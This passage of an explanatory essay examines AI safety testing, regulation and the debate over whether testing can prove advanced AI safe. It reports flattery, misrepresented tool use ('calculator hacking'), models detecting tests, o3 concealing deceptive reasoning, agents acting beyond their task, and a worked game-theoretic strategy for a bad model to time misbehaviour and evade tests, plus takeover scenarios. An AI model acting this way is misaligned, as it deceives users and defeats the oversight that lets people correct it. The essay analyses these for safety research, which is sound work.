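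Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat faults such as deception and flattery as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trial looked good. It added tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The fault was corrected quickly because many users noticed it at once. Suppose instead that an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the harm, yet the update would harm 5,000 people if 500 million used it. Each case might look isolated. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update responded to a New York Times article about people who had spiralled after long conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI also said that many more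 people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Their use had changed faster than the tests, which is a clear example of distribution shift.

### Deployment Simulation, June 2026

OpenAI's testers had not thought to test for flattery. A year later the company described a method that relies less on guessing what to test, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It works as follows:

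1. Researchers take recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove information that identifies anyone.
2. They delete the current model's last reply and have the new model write one in its place.
3. Another AI model reads the new replies and counts those that show each known kind of misbehaviour. A separate automated search looks for new kinds.
4. After release, the researchers count again in real conversations and compare the result with their forecast.

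They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if a model misbehaved in 10 out of 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be either 15 or about 7 out of 100,000.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports 13 cases in which the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7, about as many as random guessing would get.

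The simulation did less well when compared with the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts fixed in advance, the simulation came closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which matter most for a decision to release. The trial was imperfect because the forecasts included an improvement OpenAI made to the method after GPT-5.4 came out.

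The worst forecast was for a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and engineers can probably reduce these differences. The method did detect calculator hacking when the researchers applied it to an earlier release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they identified in that period.

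Unlike a boiler, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave better. Replaying real conversations also addresses this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled almost all of the traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones, so the simulation was nearly representative in this respect.

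OpenAI acknowledges that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. OpenAI also acknowledges that the old conversations may be a poor guide if people use the new model differently, and that some kinds of misbehaviour are visible only while the model's written reasoning remains readable. It therefore still needs testers who deliberately try to provoke rare and serious failures.

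Outsiders can use the method with public data, but their forecasts will be less accurate. When OpenAI tried it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. A regulator who wanted the more accurate forecasts would have to get them from the company.

### The pause reported in July 2026

Replaying a single reply reveals little about how a model behaves when it works alone for hours or days. OpenAI had built such a model and let a limited group of its staff use it under monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that the model had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured, and that the company had earlier paused access.

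Engineers turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer tasks. They also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each looks acceptable. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user. When the engineers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by the July report, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

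OpenAI presented this as support for iterative deployment. It is better support than the GPT-4o case, because the company found the problem while few people had access and had already arranged a way to stop. The replay is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because it covered a small set of situations that engineers already knew about. AECL's repairs to the Therac-25 had the same limitation. The monitor may protect against more, as the Therac-25's shutdown circuit did, if it can detect harmful work whose cause nobody has foreseen.

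No law required OpenAI to pause, and outsiders know about the episode mainly because the company described it.

### Lawsuits and the FTC: proof after the harm

In an American lawsuit, the injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that the company rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

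Such cases let families demand internal documents, which may show what a company knew. Causation is harder to prove because a model's answers depend on everything the user has typed, and its maker cannot fully explain those answers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, must also prove that a company deceived consumers, or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. These demands give the agency evidence it could not otherwise get, but they concern models already in use.

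### California and the European Union: duties to produce evidence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, noted that it protects whistleblowers and penalises companies that break their published commitments. To win a case, the state must show that the company broke the law's requirements or its own promises, but not that its model is dangerous. However, the company writes those promises itself, and it can release a model without getting the state to accept its safety evidence.

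Anthropic also said that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that American states generally passed bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Some proposals would have reduced companies' liability. In April 2026 Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill that would have done so for catastrophes, telling Fortune (2026) that it amounted to a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

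The European Union's AI Act places more responsibility on developers. Since 2 August 2025, they have had to document new general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike drug companies, developers don't need approval before they release a model.

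The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes what an injured person must prove. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must still show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must also presume a defect or a link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can then try to disprove it.

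The directive also accounts for products that change after sale. A maker is usually not liable if the defect arose after it sold the product, unless the defect came from a software update under its control. The maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The defence would probably not have covered GPT-4o's flattery, which a suitable test could have found.

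### The bills before Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also replace state laws on the most advanced models, including SB 53.

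On 16 October Politico published a rival draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft would let these evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them and set standards. A lawyer quoted in the article expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

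Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by getting a federal court to agree. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of allowing the release.

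This is almost the reverse of the rule for drugs. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by pointing out that evidence was missing, whereas under Anthropic's draft missing evidence would count in the developer's favour. The threshold is especially hard to meet when nobody can reliably predict a machine's behaviour, because the department would have to forecast an imminent disaster that the developer's own tests might not reveal.

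A court hearing does protect companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons, and Hashim notes that the government had already targeted Anthropic. Hashim also prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of AI that escapes containment or automates AI research. But the draft was weaker than Anthropic's public position suggested. In June, Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

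Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company's draft bill did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Critics had objected that the draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough", and the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

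*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor reported in September that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, but the senators had not released the text.

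## The dispute over whether AI can be made safe by testing and correction

Lawmakers who want the power to block dangerous AI models have to decide what evidence would show that a model is safe. AI researchers disagree about whether testing and correction can provide that evidence. Correction worked for GPT-4o because people could see the fault, withdraw the update and try again. It is unclear whether lessons learned that way will still apply to AI systems that are far more capable and could do irreversible harm. Much of the dispute is therefore about distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used.

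### OpenAI's argument from continuous progress

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on steady progress, which would let developers apply the lessons of one model to the next and give society time to adapt. In that case, the company wrote in 2025, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI also combines several safeguards, including safety training, monitoring after release and information security, so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed. As with a reactor's pumps, this helps much less if a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once.

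Critics doubt that progress is steady enough. Mowshowitz considers the assumption far too strong and thinks AI has already changed abruptly several times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It questions what OpenAI means by "continuous", since forecasters usually use the word for progress that follows the past trend. It also puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, whose plan relies on unproven assumptions.

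AI capabilities can improve along a smooth trend and still advance too fast for researchers to keep up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Most of the tasks were in software.

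OpenAI's chief scientist has since taken a more cautious position than the company did in 2025. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023. He believes that no company has solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He still sees defending against attacks by other AI as a strong reason to train smarter models, and he wants developers to build up safety cases as they go.

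### Achiam's specifications

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed by adopting the safety practices common in other professional fields. A year later he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. He later led OpenAI's mission alignment team. The company has since disbanded the team and made him its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

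A specification gives testers something definite to check. If it allows a model to state a wrong drug dose at most once in 100,000 answers, then by the 3/n rule testers need about 300,000 answers without an error to show that the model complies. OpenAI now publishes such a specification, called the Model Spec.

But writing a specification does not make a trained model follow it. Developers usually have another AI score the model's actions against the specification during training. Pachocki writes that this can work very well in the average case but can also be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered.

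### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He does not claim to be an expert in their methods, but describes what they required:

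- Engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters.
- They know the conditions it will face, including temperature, vibration and deliberate attack.
- They have a model that starts from the properties of the parts and firmly predicts that the whole device will work.
- They design tests to produce many measurements, not just a pass or a fail, and compare these with the model. A mismatch can reveal something the model leaves out.

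They also assemble the device with great care, and their organisation investigates faults and near misses. The probe's builders could test their sensor against heat and radiation but not inside the sun's atmosphere, and the sensor worked the first time. De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet cabin did not meet the last two requirements, because the company had no trusted calculation of the stress to compare with a measurement.

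Byrnes thinks advanced AI fails the first requirement. The AI he has in mind could found and run a company by itself, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that invents new kinds of work will similarly face situations its developers could not have described.

Byrnes still considers the practices on the list the bare minimum when the conditions that matter differ from those tested and the first failure is irreversible. Trial and error fails in that situation, though it would be enough if developers could run unlimited, harmless tests under exactly the conditions that matter. He suggests that a specification might describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but admits he does not know how to write or test such a specification.

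### Objections to Byrnes

Several people have suggested that a specification only has to say what an AI must not do, and that the law already provides a long list. Byrnes replies that a capable AI that follows the letter of any list, however long, will find loopholes. If developers could make an AI follow the spirit of the rules, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. This is a good answer to Achiam's proposal, though Byrnes may undervalue the list as a guide for human testers.

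One commenter pointed out that AI companies already write ever longer specifications, and that many people trust this experience more than abstract arguments about future systems. Another proposed first making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, just as making a car safe is worthwhile even if it does not solve every traffic problem. Byrnes compared this to a car built for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour, which might work 99.99 per cent of the time there but fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepted that language models could become that reliable in familiar conditions, but noted that after years of work nobody had built one that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

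Byrnes also considers the objection that AI will improve gradually, so no single step will be large. He compares this situation to the fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. The comparison needs qualifying, because physicists could learn a lot from small explosions if they measured them and checked the results against a theory. They would learn much less by only noticing that the air had not caught fire.

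A commenter with experience of highly reliable computer systems thought redundancy might help, because developers will run a whole data centre of AIs and the well-behaved ones could police the few that misbehave. But copies of one model share its faults, so they may fail together, as the two identical computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket did.

A simpler proposal was a switch, disconnected from all networks, that cuts power to the data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable without understanding the AI, as a reactor's containment building can work without anyone foreseeing the accident. The switch would protect people only if the operators recognised the danger in time and the AI was not running elsewhere.

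### Yudkowsky and Soares: only one real attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most extreme version of the argument about irreversible failure in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers must align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before it can kill everyone or resist correction. They say the alignment must still hold once the AI has that power, because nobody would survive to correct a failure.

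The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, asks the reader to imagine making a colleague named Bob the dictator of a country. People could test whether he would abuse his power by first making him the mock dictator of a town, but his good behaviour would prove little because the townspeople could still overpower him. Researchers could similarly try to convince an AI in a laboratory that it had a real chance to take control. To know whether its reaction was a reliable guide to how it would act if it really could, they would need a theory of how its mind works and how it would change as the AI became more capable. They could not fully test this theory until the danger was real.

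In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they suspect that AI's abilities jump at certain thresholds, but that their argument does not depend on this.

They often compare AI to space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* develops the comparison, noting that software updates cannot fix many kinds of error on a distant probe. Good engineers know this and prepare obsessively, but still succeed only some of the time.

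A comment on the essay quotes a reply to Yudkowsky from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano accused him of confusing the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that developers can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano is right that the first claim does not imply the second. The Parker probe's sensor had only one chance to work in the sun's atmosphere, but its builders learned a great deal from heat and radiation tests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can discover many details about weak AIs, so the disagreement is about how much of that knowledge will carry over to powerful ones.

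### Barak's reply: failures that grow

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects much of what people learn from testing and correcting weaker AI to carry over to stronger AI. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he criticises the book for dividing AI development into a "before" and an "after". He imagines many generations of an AI called Bob, where one does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and an even later one might run a town. For the first visible failure to be fatal, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other tasks. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see failures of increasing size. He accepts that they might explain these away or fail to correct them, and that the result could still be a catastrophe, but says people would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

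A reply to Barak's post shows how smooth progress could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of taking control rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the chance reaches 23 per cent. Observers would see nothing wrong for 22 days, and then the AI would try to take control. Barak answers that several companies will be running many copies of similar models, and that some copies would probably try too early and get caught.

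Another commenter worried that AIs might learn to hide their aims reliably long before they were able to take control. Researchers could then catch and study only the less capable AIs, but their methods would have to work on the more capable ones. Barak agrees that this is among the hardest things to study, though he still expects to learn something useful from current models.

Experience so far supports Barak's position on faults that a model does not conceal, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the misbehaviour of OpenAI's long-running model. Neither case shows that people would notice a fault if the model were hiding it.

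### What 1,000 clean tests show

Some of the disagreement is about what a tester may conclude when tests find no flaws. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes software. Its developer thinks the model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good model never inserts a security flaw on purpose, while a bad one does so at random on 1 per cent of tasks. The developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no flaws.

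A good model would certainly pass. The chance that a bad one would pass is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.000043

The odds that the model is bad started at 1 to 1, so they are now 0.000043 to 1, or about 1 in 23,000.

This reassuring answer depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent. The same 1,000 tests say much less about a model that misbehaves rarely:

| How often a bad model misbehaves | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Chance that a model that passed is bad | Expected failures in 10,000 uses of a bad model |
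|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 48% | 1 |

In the last row, the developer has learned almost nothing from the tests. That matters a great deal if a single failure could be irreversible, though it may not if a failure means one faulty program that somebody can repair.

The calculation also fails if the model can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect emissions tests, and they switched to a low-emission mode during them.

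Tests regain some of their value when they are realistic. Suppose a bad model faces 1,000 tests that it cannot tell from real use. It can choose how often to misbehave, and it gains only from flaws it inserts after release. If it misbehaves with probability p, its best choice is the p that maximises (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p, which is 1/1,001. Kovařík and colleagues find that it then has about a 37 per cent chance of passing and, if released, inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. The tests catch it more often than not, and the need to pass them makes it behave well most of the time. This is a good reason to make tests resemble ordinary use, as OpenAI tried to do with Deployment Simulation. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the result assumes testers recognise every flaw they see, which real testers often do not.

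### Whether corrections carry over

When a company trains a model to stop misbehaving in one situation, it needs the correction to work in other situations too, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026). The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas themselves, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. AECL's early repairs to the Therac-25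 similarly removed particular faults without making the machine safe.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found only that some methods carry over well.

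OpenAI similarly found that when it improved its long-running model's results on the tests built from earlier failures, the model also behaved more safely in real use. But Pachocki describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but still did other things outside their task. These actions went against the spirit of values the company had taught them in other settings. He also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

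A correction can even teach a model to conceal the fault. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and kept the behaviour. Concealment doesn't require anything like cunning, as an earlier experiment with self-copying computer programs showed. Researchers tried to keep the programs from multiplying too fast by checking their rate at particular times and removing the fast ones. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

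These findings favour Christiano's view that developers can learn from experiments, since some training methods clearly work better than others, but they do not justify confidence that a correction will hold in a very different situation. Nobody has tested any of the methods on an AI that could take control, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say this is the case that matters. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of it and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

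### What interpretability research can explain

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, might eventually provide the predictive model that Byrnes asks for. Researchers can already explain some individual answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how a Claude model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation correctly predicted what would happen in a condition nobody had tried, which is the kind of understanding that matters for safety. But the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

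In September 2026 Pachocki still compared the work to neuroscience, where researchers understand small mechanisms but cannot fully describe what the whole system does. Being able to explain how a model names a state capital does not let researchers predict how it would use real power.

OpenAI relies more on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It avoids training directly on this text so that training does not reward the models for hiding anything in it. Pachocki reports that the method remains critical but is becoming less dependable. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

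### Kroll and colleagues: hazards that organisations ignore

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that its makers must reinvent safety. They argue that before disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Fukushima, people usually knew of the danger, but their organisations did not act on it for social, political or economic reasons. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, some engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold.

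Their AI example is a health care model that helped decide which high-risk patients received extra care. It used past medical costs to estimate how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend much less than others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but did not notice that their choice of measure had introduced it. They could have found the problem by asking what medical costs measure, without knowing how a neural network works inside.

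Kroll and colleagues therefore want companies to examine the people, incentives and procedures around the model as well as the model itself. They recommend senior safety staff, traceable decisions, honest reviews after near misses, and a culture that tolerates habitual critics. Such a culture might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when it overrode testers who felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off.

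The Boeing 737 MAX fits their account well, but thalidomide does not, because nobody had identified its harm to embryos before it went on sale. Hindsight is also a danger, since investigators who know how an accident happened can easily pick out the one warning that mattered from the many that did not.

Kroll and colleagues are less persuasive when they dismiss the risk of human extinction as speculation that draws attention away from existing systems. They themselves conclude that organisations tend to ignore warnings from their experts. OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly warned that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, which is a reason to examine the hazard. Byrnes also has a low opinion of AI companies, saying they lack the ability, the culture, the time and generally even the desire to do high-reliability engineering. Unlike Kroll and colleagues,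 he thinks developers also need a scientific understanding that nobody yet has.

### Safety through decisions made during development

Britain introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, and AI developers have recently adopted the idea. In the March paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-case specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the AI versions mostly defend a finished model on the grounds that its developer could not find anything wrong with it. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash", and that tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step among many.

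An AI developer following this approach would start before training. It might change the training data or methods to limit what a model can do with chemical and biological weapons, or consider whether a new design would make the model's written reasoning harder to follow. It would keep revising the safety case until it retired the model. Without this work, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve a decision somebody has already made.

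*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases are harder to make for AI. A traditional safety case starts from a precise specification and divides the system into parts whose behaviour engineers understand, but developers discover what an AI model can do only after they have trained it. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that developers update continually with new test results, and that often compare an AI with the system it replaces rather than with a fixed standard.

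They are right that a developer can deduce only so much from a model's design, but it must still justify the choices it controls, such as the training data, the access it gives the model and the pace of release. The comparison with aircraft also leaves out the decades of service experience with similar designs that helped aircraft engineers make good decisions.

### Making a decision maker's understanding assessable

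A sound safety case may not help the person who has to approve a release if that person doesn't understand it. In the past, engineers could hardly write a good case without understanding the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues fear that this is no longer true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that seem coherent even if nobody understands the subject. They propose requiring decision makers to demonstrate their understanding, using two documents.

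The first, called the Understanding Basis, must show that the argument for safety is logically consistent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside sources or explains why it does not. It also lists the argument's simplifications and shows that each is true enough for the decision. For instance, an engineer who treats air as frictionless would have to show that friction is too small to matter for this design.

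In the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and provides evidence for the claim. The evidence covers four subjects:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision and its context
- the reasons for framing the decision in that way

For each subject, the person must show they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement also records what the person does not understand and whether that matters.

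The requirement to predict seems especially useful. Before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an examiner could have asked its officials how far MCAS would move the tail if one vane gave a false reading. Officials who did not know about the increased limit would have answered wrongly, and somebody might have noticed the gap in their knowledge in time.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In one, a fictional robotics company was deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The danger was that the agent might be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims. The other case was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they chose because the stakes and the uncertainty are so high. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, as well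 as to document decisions.

The method cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. For a very advanced AI, an honest statement might have to be that no one can predict how the system will behave, and Barrett and colleagues consider that worth knowing before a release. Their trial also left out the most important step. They devised tests of a decision maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone, so nobody yet knows whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a system from one who has memorised the answers.
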